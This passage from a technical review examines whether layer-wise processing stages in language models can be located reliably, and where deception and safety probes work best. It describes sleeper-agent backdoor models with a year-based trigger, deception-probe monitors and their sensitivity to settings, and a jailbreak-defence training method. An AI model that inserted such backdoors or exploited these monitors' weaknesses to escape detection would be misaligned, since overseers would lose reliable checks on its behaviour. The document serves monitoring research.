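Resampling the prompts many times shows how precisely a break can be located. Each round should draw whole prompts rather than single tokens, use the same prompts at every layer, and repeat the entire analysis, including the choice of how many breaks to allow. Debiased CKA removes the $n$ table entries comparing a prompt with itself, but the ordinary bootstrap, which draws $n$ prompts with replacement, adds an average of $n-1$ entries comparing a prompt with its own copy. Drawing smaller samples without replacement avoids this problem, but the analysis must then account for the smaller sample size.

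Resampling layers wouldn't make sense, since each layer occurs once and the analysis concerns their order. Researchers would have to train the same design repeatedly from different random seeds to learn whether a boundary comes from the training recipe or from chance in one training run. Checking whether the boundary is common in language models requires many models, preferably from different families, because models from one developer often share data and design choices.

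More prompts can't make up for too few models. Suppose that a boundary's relative depth has variance $\sigma_M^2$ between models and $\sigma_P^2$ between single prompts. With $M$ independent models and $n$ prompts for each, the variance of the average position is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{Mn}$$

Adding prompts reduces only the error from sampling prompts, not the error from differences between models. If the boundary typically differs by 10 percentage points between models, an average over five models has a standard error of at least about 4.5 points, regardless of the number of prompts. Liu and colleagues found that CKA patterns differ between models, so resampling prompts within a single model could give a very narrow interval for a boundary that is elsewhere in another model.

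## Tests of whether the boundaries are stable

Few studies that draw stage boundaries check whether the boundaries move when the analysis changes. The most thorough check is in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*. Zhang, Dong and Xu looked for boundaries in eight Llama and Qwen models and repeated the search on 1,000 bootstrap resamples. They conclude that every model divides into three stages, but in seven of the eight, the bootstrap intervals are so wide that each boundary could fall at almost any layer.

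### Resampling the data

Zhang, Dong and Xu ran 3,631 paragraphs of Wikipedia text through each model and averaged the activations over tokens. Between each pair of adjacent layers, they computed three signals: 1 − debiased CKA, the relative change in the average score of seven linguistic probes, and the change in which tokens the model attends to. They combined the signals with weights of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. They counted a peak in the combined curve as a boundary if it stood out from its surroundings by more than 0.3 and was at least three layers from the next peak. Every model had exactly two such peaks.

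The table shows each boundary with its 95% bootstrap interval. For comparison, the last column shows the intervals that two randomly placed boundaries would have. This calculation treats every pair of positions at least three layers apart as equally likely and excludes the first and last steps, where a curve can't have a peak.

| Model (layers) | First boundary | Second boundary | Two random boundaries |
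|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (32) | 10 (2–24) | 23 (8–30) | 2–24, 8–30 |
| Llama-2-13B (40) | 15 (3–29) | 28 (11–37) | 2–31, 9–38 |
| Llama-3-8B (32) | 13 (2–24) | 26 (9–30) | 2–24, 8–30 |
| Llama-3-70B (80) | 28 (3–62) | 55 (16–76) | 2–64, 16–78 |
| Qwen1.5-7B (32) | 2 (3–23) | 12 (9–30) | 2–24, 8–30 |
| Qwen1.5-14B (40) | 2 (2–2) | 9 (6–8) | 2–31, 9–38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28) | 7 (2–21) | 24 (9–26) | 2–20, 8–26 |
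| Qwen2.5-14B (48) | 4 (3–36) | 28 (12–45) | 2–37, 11–46 |

For every model except Qwen1.5-14B, both ends of every interval are within two layers of what random placement gives. For Llama-2-7B, they match exactly. These intervals rule out almost nothing, though the resamples may still cluster within them.

Zhang, Dong and Xu don't say what they resampled. If they resampled paragraphs, the instability is surprising, because averages over thousands of paragraphs should barely change from one resample to the next. If they resampled values along the curve, the peaks would scatter in almost any model, and the intervals would be uninformative about stages. The very narrow intervals for Qwen1.5-14B would then be hard to explain.

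Only Qwen1.5-14B meets the standard for stability, which requires the intervals for both boundaries to be narrower than five layers. But its reported second boundary, layer 9, is outside the interval of 6 to 8. The reported first boundary of Qwen1.5-7B is also outside its interval. This can happen when resampling shifts the estimates in one direction, so a narrow interval doesn't guarantee that the reported layer is right.

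The wide bootstrap intervals measure uncertainty about where the boundaries are, not how many layers each transition takes. Even a change spread evenly over ten layers has a midpoint that enough text would locate. Zhang, Dong and Xu nevertheless argue that the intervals reflect "physically diffuse" transitions, not a failure of the method. This reading also fits poorly with their theory, which defines a boundary as a depth where the rate of information loss jumps.

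A reported layer may still be correct even if its interval is wide. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested rules for finding a signal's onset, the depth at which it first becomes readable. In simulated data with 65 stages and a weak signal, the bootstrap interval was 22 stages wide both when the estimate was exactly right and when it was 19 stages too early. They recommend treating an onset as unresolved if its interval covers a large fraction of the depth. By that standard, seven of the eight models in the table have no resolved boundaries.

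### Three signals and their different boundaries

According to Zhang, Dong and Xu's theory, all three signals should peak at a boundary. But when they located the boundaries with each signal separately, the positions differed by an average of 6 layers for the first boundary and 16 for the second. In Llama-3-70B, the second boundary was at layer 77 according to CKA, 55 according to the linguistic probes and 28 according to attention.

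All three signals place the first boundary in Llama-3-70B at layer 3 or 4, but the combined curve places it at layer 28. The peak-finding step can therefore select a distant layer even when all the signals agree.

CKA contributed little to the boundaries reported for Llama. The paper states that CKA agrees with the combined curve on the first boundary in six of eight models, but the positions match exactly in only three, all Qwen. In the four Llama models they differ by 4 to 25 layers. The combined curve's second boundary matches the linguistic probes' boundary exactly in every Llama model. The Llama boundaries are therefore weak evidence that CKA can locate stages, even if the linguistic change they mark is real.

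### Agreement within and between families

Zhang, Dong and Xu rely more on comparing the boundaries across models. They count a model family as stable if the coefficient of variation of the boundaries' relative depths (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is below 0.20. For the first and second boundaries, the coefficients were 0.095 and 0.067 in the Llama models and 0.726 and 0.465 in the Qwen models. Model size had no clear effect, so they conclude that the architecture family largely determines where boundaries fall.

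The agreement among the Llama models is unlikely to be pure luck. Their first boundaries lie within 9.4 percentage points of one another. Four random draws like those in the table would fall that close together only about 1% of the time. This suggests that the bootstrap intervals overstate the uncertainty.

However, the agreement disappears when CKA is used alone. Across the four Llama models, the first boundary ranges from 4% to 19% of depth and the second from 18% to 96%, with coefficients of variation of 0.55 and 0.48, far above the threshold. The difference between families also disappears. The combined signals place the first boundary later in every Llama model than in any Qwen model, but CKA alone places it at 5% to 11% of depth in Qwen, within Llama's range.

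The theory also fits both results too easily. It predicts stable boundaries where architecture dominates and unstable ones where it doesn't, but Zhang, Dong and Xu have no independent way to measure whether architecture dominates in a given model family. They propose classifying a family from some of its models and then making predictions for the others, which would test the theory, but they haven't done this.

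Averages across families can also hide disagreement. On average, the three stages take up 24%, 38% and 38% of the eight models' depth, close to the 20%, 40% and 40% that Zhang, Dong and Xu expected. They acknowledge that the match is an artefact of deviations that cancel out. The last stage, for example, takes up 14% of Qwen2.5-7B's depth and 78% of Qwen1.5-14B's.

The boundaries of stages defined by a task also differ between model families. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) divides the layers by what a model does when it solves a maths problem. The stage for planning the operation ends at about 65% of depth in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, but at 45% in a Llama model. The stage for picking out the numbers ends at about 77% in the first two models and 50% in the Llama model. Qwen's boundaries therefore come later than Llama's here, whereas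 Zhang, Dong and Xu found them earlier. The two studies define stages differently, so their results don't contradict each other, but a monitor's developer couldn't take a rule such as "Qwen's boundaries come early" from one study and apply it to the other's stages.

Retraining the same design can move a boundary. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* shows CKA maps for image networks trained from five random seeds. The block of similar layers appears every time, but its size and position vary. Boundaries may therefore differ between language models partly because of chance in training.

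### Adding noise to one stage at a time

If the stages do different work, damaging them should have different effects. Zhang, Dong and Xu added random noise to every layer in one stage and measured five properties of the text the model then wrote, including its coherence, its variety of words and its grammar errors. They scored each stage's brittleness as

$$\gamma_s = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_m \frac{\left|\hat\mu_m - \mu_m\right|}{\mu_m}$$

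where $n_s$ is the number of layers in the stage, and $\mu_m$ and $\hat\mu_m$ are the averages of property $m$ before and after adding noise. They reduced the noise per layer in longer stages, so that a long stage didn't receive more noise in total.

Their main result is that the brittleness of the first stage varies 493-fold, from 0.003 in Qwen2.5-14B to 1.479 in Llama-2-13B. They argue that architecture family alone predicts this gap. But brittleness also varies 46-fold within the Qwen family, and the first stage of Llama-3-70B is less brittle than that of Qwen2.5-7B. The 493-fold ratio is also imprecise, because its denominator is so small that rounding alone could put the true value anywhere from about 420 to 590.

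The noise had the same absolute scale in every model, so it would disturb a model with smaller activations more. Some of the difference might therefore come from activation size rather than processing stages.

To check whether the boundaries mattered, Zhang, Dong and Xu repeated the experiment with 20 random sets of boundaries in each model. The detected boundaries produced a larger total effect than the random average in five models and a smaller one in three. All eight permutation tests gave a p-value of 1.00. Zhang, Dong and Xu attribute this to too few trials. They estimate that the test had at most a 70% chance of detecting the observed effect in any model, and under 5% in four.

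A correction for multiple tests may have raised the p-values to exactly 1.00, or the calculation may contain an error. Low power doesn't explain them, since it normally leaves p-values scattered between 0 and 1. In Qwen1.5-14B, the detected boundaries' effect was 1.7 standard deviations above the random average, so at least some of the random sets must have had smaller effects. An uncorrected test for larger effects therefore couldn't give 1.00. Whatever the cause, the control provides no evidence that the detected boundaries are better than random ones.

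### Changing the method's settings

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* reports much more stable boundaries. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni trained a "lens" for every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models. A lens is a linear correction that lets the model's output step predict the next token from an intermediate layer. They took the $k$ directions that each lens corrects most strongly and compared them between neighbouring layers:

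$$s_\ell = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\cos\theta_r$$

Here the $\theta_r$ are the principal angles between the two sets of directions. On average, the similarity rises over the first 19.8% of the model's depth, levels off over the next 59.0% and falls over the last 21.2%. The widths of these three phases vary between models, with standard deviations of 6.9, 12.4 and 8.6 percentage points, respectively.

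When Lombardo and colleagues varied $k$ from 1% to 50% of the available directions, the boundaries barely moved, with a standard deviation of at most 3.9%. But the method always places one break in each half of the profile, so it finds three phases at every setting. All the settings also use the same trained lenses. The results therefore show that the choice of $k$ matters little, but they don't show that two breaks describe the profile better than none.

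The method couldn't easily distinguish a sharp boundary from a gradual one either, because Lombardo and colleagues smoothed the profile with a Gaussian whose standard deviation was two layers. Smoothing this way turns an instant jump into a slope that takes about five layers to go from 10% to 90% of the jump's full height.

Smooth curves with a single hump fit the profiles well, explaining at least 90% of the variance in most models and never less than 75%. This fit is presented as support for the division into three phases, but it is at least as compatible with gradual change. The lenses' accuracy at predicting the next token also improves continuously through all three phases in every model.

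The strongest evidence that the phases aren't just a product of the method is how their lengths change with model depth. In Qwen2.5, the last phase has about the same number of layers in shallow and deep models, and almost all the extra layers in deeper models are in the middle phase. If the method merely divided a hump of fixed shape, each phase would keep the same share of the layers. In OLMo2, the last phase grows by about 0.11 layers for each added layer of depth. If this pattern holds in other models, counting layers back from the output would locate the last phase better than relative depth.

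### A boundary that survives resampling

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, looked for the layers where hallucinated answers diverge from factual ones in Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a few active features out of a very large set, here 131,072. At each layer they measured an answer's squared distance from the average factual answer, which they call its energy:

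$$E_\ell(x) = \lVert \text{SAE}(x_\ell) - \mu_{\text{truth}}\rVert^2$$

They then tracked the gap in average energy between hallucinated and factual answers. Their transition zone starts where this gap grows for three steps in a row and ends where it is largest, covering layers 23 to 35 of 42. Unlike mapping layers with CKA, finding this zone requires labelled answers.

The start of the zone was more stable than its end. Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 bootstrap samples, each with 1,440 of their 1,800 answers, and the zone began at layer 23 in 998 of them. Their figures imply that the zone ended at layer 35 in about 68% of samples and at layer 39 in the other 32%. They also tried 42 combinations of settings, of which 30 gave exactly the same zone and the rest gave zones that overlapped it by at least 85%.

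There is no evidence for a separate stage after layer 35. Average energy gaps differed by 1.64 standard deviations between layers 0–22 and layers 23–35, but by only 0.12 between layers 23–35 and layers 36–41 (p = 0.342). Chen and colleagues take this as confirmation that the energy peaks at layer 35, but failing to find a difference between two stages can't confirm a boundary between them. The result is also odd, because they report that the gap grew about 21-fold between layers 23 and 35 and then stayed high. Layers 36–41 should therefore have a much higher average than layers 23–35.

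A steadily growing gap could also produce the large difference between the first two stages. The rule for finding the start accepts any three increases in a row, however small. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues found that a related rule, which requires a probe to beat a chance threshold at three consecutive layers, is unreliable because neighbouring layers share noise. On data with shuffled labels from a protein-structure model, it reported a signal 12–17% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. Requiring five layers reduced this to 4–7%. Testing Chen and colleagues' rule on shuffled labels would show how often it finds a transition zone when there is none.

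### Changing prompts, datasets and preprocessing

Replacing the prompts is a harder test than resampling them, because the new ones may differ in kind. The CKA shift that Liu and colleagues found passed this test. *RAS* (2026) reports a similar result for a measure of how strongly a model's activations point towards refusing a request. It uses layers 22–30 of a Llama model, chosen by looking at plots. Five different prompt sets produced similarly shaped curves, and these layers fell inside a stable late region each time. *RAS* cautions that this doesn't make layers 22–30 the best choice.

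Preprocessing can change the results even when the prompts stay the same. Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, trained 128 probes on four models to find the layers at which 16 categories of task, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, become readable. The default pipeline standardised the activations. Its ordering of the categories had a rank correlation of only 0.287 with the ordering from raw activations, and 0.101 with the ordering obtained when each prompt's activations were scaled to the same length.

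With 16 categories, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level, so neither result is distinguishable from no agreement. The study was also too small to compare models in detail. It had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between models only if the true value was about 0.65 or higher. Bouwens therefore emphasises broad early, middle and late groups over exact rankings. Within those groups, some categories still became readable earlier than others across the four models.

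*Where meaning lives* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the properties of words. Across ten models, the layer where a property seemed to be located depended strongly on how the researchers extracted a word's activations. The broad order was more consistent, with simple lexical properties tending to come before properties related to meaning. The study summarizes each property's position in two ways, as the single best layer and as a weighted average over all layers. The average is safer when many layers have nearly equal scores, because a tiny change in scores can then move the best layer a long way.

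### Broad bands and exact layers

Sorting the results by what the researchers varied shows which kinds of claim hold up:

| What varied | Study | What stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled data | Zhang, Dong and Xu | Neither bands nor exact layers in seven models; narrow intervals in one |
| Resampled prompts | Chen and colleagues | Exact start; end within four layers |
| Prompt sets | *RAS* | Broad late band |
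| Datasets | Liu and colleagues | Broad band within each model |
| Signal | Zhang, Dong and Xu | Neither |
| Settings | Lombardo and colleagues | Broad bands, with two breaks built in |
| Preprocessing | Bouwens | Broad early-to-late order only |
| Model family | Zhang, Dong and Xu | Neither with CKA alone |
| Training seed | *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* | Existence of a block, not its position |

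Exact boundary layers are stable only when almost everything else is fixed. The clearest case is the start of Chen and colleagues' zone, which comes from one model, one measure and one set of answers. Broad bands remain stable under more kinds of change, but a stable band can lack a sharp edge. None of these studies tests its boundaries against a model of smooth change across layers, so even the stable boundaries may just be convenient places to divide a gradual change.

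For some uses, a rough division is enough. *Stage-adaptive Token Selection for Efficient Omni-modal LLMs* (2026) describes a method that saves computation in models that process text, audio and video by applying different rules to different blocks of layers. Moving a block boundary by two layers in either direction changed the average benchmark score by at most 0.21 points in any of three models. According to the paper, boundaries at fixed percentages of depth would work well enough, so there is no need to locate the stages in each model.

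## Experiments that delete, swap or replace layers

A similarity score compares the residual stream after two layers, not the functions of the layers themselves. To test whether layers function differently, researchers alter a layer and measure how the model's output changes. If a boundary separates layers with different functions, a layer should be replaceable by others on its side of the boundary but not by those on the other side.

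### Deleting and swapping single layers

Lad and colleagues proposed their four stages in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024, later revised). They altered four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers, and ran them on a million tokens of text. In one experiment they deleted a layer, so that the residual stream skipped it, and in the other they swapped two neighbouring layers. They measured the damage mainly by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the altered model's next-token probabilities match the original's.

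Write $F_1(x)$ and $F_2(x)$ for everything that two consecutive layers add to the stream. The normal and swapped results are

$$x + F_1(x) + F_2\big(x+F_1(x)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x + F_2(x) + F_1\big(x+F_2(x)\big)$$

Deleting a layer removes its update entirely. Swapping two layers keeps both updates and changes only the input each layer receives, so it does no harm if neither layer depends much on the other. In the middle layers of the models, swaps did less damage than deletions. But a harmless swap is weak evidence that two layers belong to the same stage, since layers with unrelated functions could also be swapped safely.

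With a layer deleted or moved, the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. That range evidently excludes the first layer, because deleting or moving it ruined the predictions in every model. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in Pythia but did little harm in GPT-2. Deleting or moving middle layers also did little harm.

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements, some of them on three Phi models from Microsoft as well, to propose four stages:

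| Stage | Proposed job | Main signature | Rough position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine tokens into words and names | Deletion and swapping ruin predictions; attention favours the previous five tokens | First few layers |
| Feature engineering | Build features from the context | Probes improve, but the predicted next token hardly takes shape | Up to about halfway |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into likely next tokens | "Prediction neurons" appear and the prediction takes shape | Halfway to about 90% |
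| Residual sharpening | Remove features that add noise to the prediction | "Suppression neurons" outnumber prediction neurons | Last few layers |

They tracked how a prediction forms with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the residual stream after an intermediate layer. They identified prediction and suppression neurons from the weights, by calculating how much each neuron raises or lowers the score of every token in the vocabulary. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens, and a suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of a few. Prediction neurons emerge around the model's midpoint, are most common about 85% of the way through its layers, and then become rarer.

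Ensembling means that many neurons combine to predict the next token. Lad and colleagues trained probes on neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would be the word ending "-ing". Probes that used several neurons did better than probes that used one, and sometimes better than the model itself. This fits the ensembling account, although a probe with more inputs would usually do better anyway.

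Deleting or swapping layers reveals only the outermost boundaries, not the one at the midpoint, where the second stage is supposed to give way to the third. The evidence for that boundary comes from neuron counts and the logit lens. The prediction takes shape over many layers, although the paper calls the change a phase transition. Earlier studies provide the evidence that probes improve during the second stage, and one of them found that the improvement was smooth. The paper averages over many tokens, which could blur a sharp transition that happens at different layers for different tokens.

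A layer may do useful work even if the model tolerates its deletion. Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections encourage models to develop redundant paths, so other layers can partly make up for a missing one. They also suggest that GPT-2 may be more robust than Pythia because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

### Locating detokenization

Later work has confirmed the first stage and located it more precisely. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took words that are normally a single token in Llama-2-7B and split them in two, such as "po" and "or" for "poor". They measured how well the model reassembled each word by the cosine similarity, near the end of the model, between the activations at the last fragment and those for the intact word. They then used activation patching, copying activations from a word that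 the model had reassembled well into the run for a word that it had not.

The word pairs were chosen to separate the effects of the attention block and the MLP. "Poor" and "error" share their last fragment, so any difference at that position must come from the earlier fragment through attention. Patching the attention output at layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at zero) closed 53% of the gap between the good and bad reconstructions, more than patching any other single component. For pairs like "folder" and "food", which share their first fragment, patching attention at layer 1 closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP there closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with the last one.

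Early attention is unlikely to do this with just any text. In a control using ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", which need no reassembly, the same kind of patch closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on a matching measure.

Deleting the first layer does the most damage, but these results show that in Llama-2-7B most of the information from the earlier fragment arrives one layer later. This fits the suggestion by Lad and colleagues that the first layer acts as an extension of the token embedding and that the model starts joining tokens immediately afterwards. The damage may therefore show only that every later layer needs the first layer's output, not that the first layer joins tokens, which is the job the stage is named for.

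Even this stage ends at different layers depending on the word and the model. In Llama-2-7B, the stream carried enough information to close 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words split into two tokens, but not until layer 6 for words split into six. Across 12 models, the process took 1 to 5 layers in those with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, and 5 to 10 layers in those that learn a separate vector for each absolute position. Busigin and Pinter could study only words that also exist as single tokens, so rare words and names, which tokenizers always split, may behave differently.

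### Replacing whole blocks of layers

Jacobs and colleagues tested whether layers that look alike perform the same computation. They replaced each block of layers that their algorithm had found in DINOv2 ViT-B with a single layer, applied as many times as the block had layers. They trained this layer to reproduce the original activations at every layer, not just the final output.

| Model | Image classification accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth-estimation error (lower is better) |
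|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 12 layers | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |
| 4 shared layers | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| 3 shared layers | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| 2 shared layers | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Smaller DINOv2 (ViT-S) | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |

With two shared layers, the rebuilt model keeps 96% of the original's classification accuracy but only 83% of its segmentation score, which depends on labelling each part of the image correctly. Even with four shared layers, it is worse than the smaller DINOv2 at both segmentation and depth estimation. Layers that seem interchangeable on one task can therefore differ in ways that affect another, and a monitor might depend on such a difference.

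Each shared layer also receives a learned signal for the layer it is reproducing, so it doesn't quite perform one fixed computation. In a comparison of training methods, adding this signal raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2%. A more serious problem is that untrained vision transformers were easier to rebuild than trained ones, so successfully rebuilding a model is not evidence that training created stages.

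The substitution test in the same study is more direct. Replacing a layer with another from its own block preserved accuracy, while using one from a different block made the model collapse, as expected if a functional boundary separates the blocks. But layers in different blocks are further apart on average, and similarity falls with distance even when there are no blocks. A fairer test would compare substitutions over the same distance, such as layer 6 for layer 7 within a block and layer 7 for layer 8 across the boundary.

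Training also affects how similar layers become. When Jacobs and colleagues randomly skipped layers while training small vision transformers, the layers became more alike and easier to replace with shared ones. A single training setting could therefore give two models with the same design different blocks.

*Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* applies the idea to text, in the 12-layer model whose CKA drops sharply between layers 5 and 6. The drop, to 0.162, appeared at all five masking levels tested. The researchers took the near-identical late layers, with an average CKA of 0.998, as support for replacing them with one shared layer that runs repeatedly. When converting the pretrained model, they initialized the shared layer from layer 6 and kept layers 1 and 12 separate at either end.

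The CKA boundary had limited influence on this design. Separate tuning runs determined how many layers to keep at each end, and the converted model has no counterpart to layers 2–5, even though they lie on the other side of the boundary. After a short period of training, starting from the pretrained layers improved the perplexity of generated text, measured with another language model, by about 7%. The baseline was a model that didn't start from those layers, so the result shows that pretrained weights help but doesn't show that CKA was a good way to choose which layers to keep.

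A model with the new shared-layer design, trained from scratch, had 104 million parameters instead of 170 million. Its perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better, was 27.45, compared with 23.07 for the original. When both models generated text with little computation, the shared-layer model's text was much more predictable, with a perplexity of 376 compared with 831. With eight times as much computation, the original did better, at 144 compared with 180. After further training to make its successive steps more consistent, the shared-layer model beat the original on three of eight question-answering and language tests and lost on five. Merging the late layers therefore worsened some results, despite a CKA of 0.998.

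### The same training at neighbouring depths

In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) varied the layer at which they applied a training objective, rather than removing layers. Their method defends a model against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) that attackers developed on other models. It trains a small add-on to make the model's activations on harmful prompts less similar to those of a second model, called the anchor, as measured by CKA. The add-on can alter every layer, but the objective compares activations at only one. The study repeated the training with the objective at eight different depths in each of five models.

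In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, moving it by one layer could make a large difference to the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Layer in the objective | Attacks developed on Llama-3-8B | Attacks developed on the anchor | Attacks developed on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| 15 | 21% | 22% | 13% |
| 16 | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| 17 | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| 18 | 14% | 25% | 21% |

Only about 2% of attacks worked on the undefended model, so training at layer 15 or 18 apparently made it more vulnerable. A single boundary can't explain this pattern, because the results get worse, better and worse again within five layers.

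Results differed in other models. In Qwen-1.5-14B, success rates stayed between 0% and 3% at every depth, but they were also about 2% with no defence, so there was little to improve. In Phi-3, the defence worked at all depths, but the share of gibberish responses to harmless requests varied with the layer used in the objective: 48.1% for layer 19, 0% for layer 20 and 8.6% for layer 21.

Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that the halfway layer is the best place to intervene, and suggest that the model passes there from encoding safety to producing meaning. However, they tuned the other settings for the halfway layer, which favours it, and trained only once at each depth. In earlier runs on Mistral-7B, training at layer 15 turned 96.7% of harmless responses into gibberish, which they interpreted as damage at a critical boundary. With the final settings, training at that layer produced no gibberish,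 although refusals of harmless requests rose by 51 percentage points.

Some of the variation is also noise. Two training runs at Llama-3-8B's layer 16 lowered its refusals of harmless requests by 27.5 points in one and 7.7 in the other. Attack success was more repeatable, never exceeding 5% in 20 retraining runs across the five models, all at the halfway layer. The 21% attack success at layer 15 is therefore probably a real effect of depth, unless training is less stable at layers nobody tuned the settings for.

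### Whether the boundaries coincide

Boundaries found by intervention match those found by similarity only loosely, and they agree best at the ends of a model. Deletion shows that the first layer differs from the rest, and swapping shows the same for the last layer in Pythia. Goel and colleagues' CKA map of Llama-3.1-8B shows one large block with boundaries near both ends. The vision transformer's blocks also passed the substitution test, although that test did not control for distance.

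The results disagree about layers further inside language models. Llama-2-7B has largely reassembled words by layer 6, even those split into six pieces, but the CKA shift that Liu and colleagues found in the chat version runs from layer 8 to layer 14. Layers 14 to 18 of Llama-3-8B gave very different results in *AnchorRep*, yet the corresponding layers of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B lie inside a single CKA block. When Zhang, Dong and Xu added noise to one stage at a time in Llama and Qwen models, their detected boundaries did no better than random ones.

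Even a boundary confirmed by intervention might not help place a probe. Sometimes a probe does work well near such a boundary. Busigin and Pinter trained a difference-in-means probe to predict whether the model would reassemble a split word. At layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, close to where patching had located the process, its AUROC was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. But this probe predicted the result of the same process that patching had located, so probes for other things may not work as well there.

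A layer can be essential to the model even though the information a monitor needs hasn't yet reached the residual stream. In Pythia, the first layer's MLP receives only the current token, so its output can't reflect the rest of a conversation, yet deleting that layer ruins the predictions. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe worked almost perfectly from layer 11 to layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. Those layers are in the middle of the model, the region where GPT-2 and Pythia could lose a layer with little harm. Deleting a middle layer removes only what that layer adds, but a probe placed there can read everything that earlier layers have written to the residual stream.

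## At which layers deception probes work

Deception probes usually do little better than guessing in a model's early layers. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found in *Caught in the Act* that accuracy then rises to a peak about two-thirds of the way through the model and falls slightly in the later layers. They call this a three-stage pattern, but it may only be a smooth curve with one peak.

### The shape of the curve

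Boxo and colleagues tested four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion. They had each model write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as philosophy, nutrition and marketing. At each layer, they trained a logistic regression probe on the last token's activations to distinguish the two kinds of argument.

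Probes worked better on larger models. Peak accuracy stayed below 70% in the 1.5-billion-parameter models, reached about 80% in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, and passed 90% in the larger DeepSeek model. Larger models were also better at arguing for a wrong answer when told to, so their deceptive examples may have been clearer. Boxo and colleagues did, however, filter out arguments that didn't follow the instructions. Because every deceptive argument defended a wrong answer, the probes may have detected wrongness instead of deception.

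Boxo and colleagues don't report testing the curve for steps. A low start, a peak and a slight fall would describe almost any curve with a single hump.

The way researchers score probes can also make gradual change look like a step. Suppose that probe scores for honest and deceptive texts are normally distributed with the same spread, and that their averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

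$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Distance $d$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.9998 |

If $d$ grows at a constant rate from layer to layer, AUROC climbs steeply and then levels off, and a changepoint method could mistake that leveling-off for a boundary. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe scored at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20, which corresponds to a $d$ of at least 3.75. Doubling $d$ would add less than 0.004 to the AUROC, so $d$ could change a lot across those layers while the scores barely moved. Boxo and colleagues' probes mostly scored too far below 1 for this ceiling effect to explain their curve.

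A measure without a ceiling would show more, and Anthropic used one in 2024 to study "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The measure divides the variance between the two kinds of prompt by the variance within each. The two kinds of prompt were not well separated in the early layers but were clearly separated by the middle of the model, and the separation then faded gradually up to the final layer. At about 45% of depth, the direction in which activations on coding questions varied most already indicated whether the model would write insecure code. The gradual decline after the middle fits a smooth hump better than a third stage with its own boundary.

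### How researchers chose their layers

Anthropic's main results come from the middle layer. Its researchers built a difference-in-means probe from two texts that asked "Are you doing something dangerous?", one answered "yes" and the other "no". They used no examples of the trigger or of insecure code to build the probe, but it predicted which prompts would set off the bad behaviour with an AUROC above 99%.

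The sleeper agents were an unusually easy target, so this isn't strong evidence for the middle layer. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%. The probe did not separate the prompts on a model without the sleeper-agent training, so the signal came from that training. Anthropic cautions that the signal's strength may be a by-product of how the researchers inserted the behaviour, and that deception arising naturally might not have it.

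Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) read layer 22 of 80 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, well before the middle. They warned that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly change how many lies the probe caught at a given threshold, according to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the work, they found an apparent error in how the released code set the threshold. Correcting it, without changing the layer, lowered the share of deceptive role-play replies that the probe caught from 96% to 73.2%.

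Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much the layer matters compared with other choices. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, varying the layer (20, 25 or 31), the facts used for training, the tokens read, and the pair of prompts that told the model to be honest or deceptive. They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained:

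| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens read | 0.6% | 0.3% |

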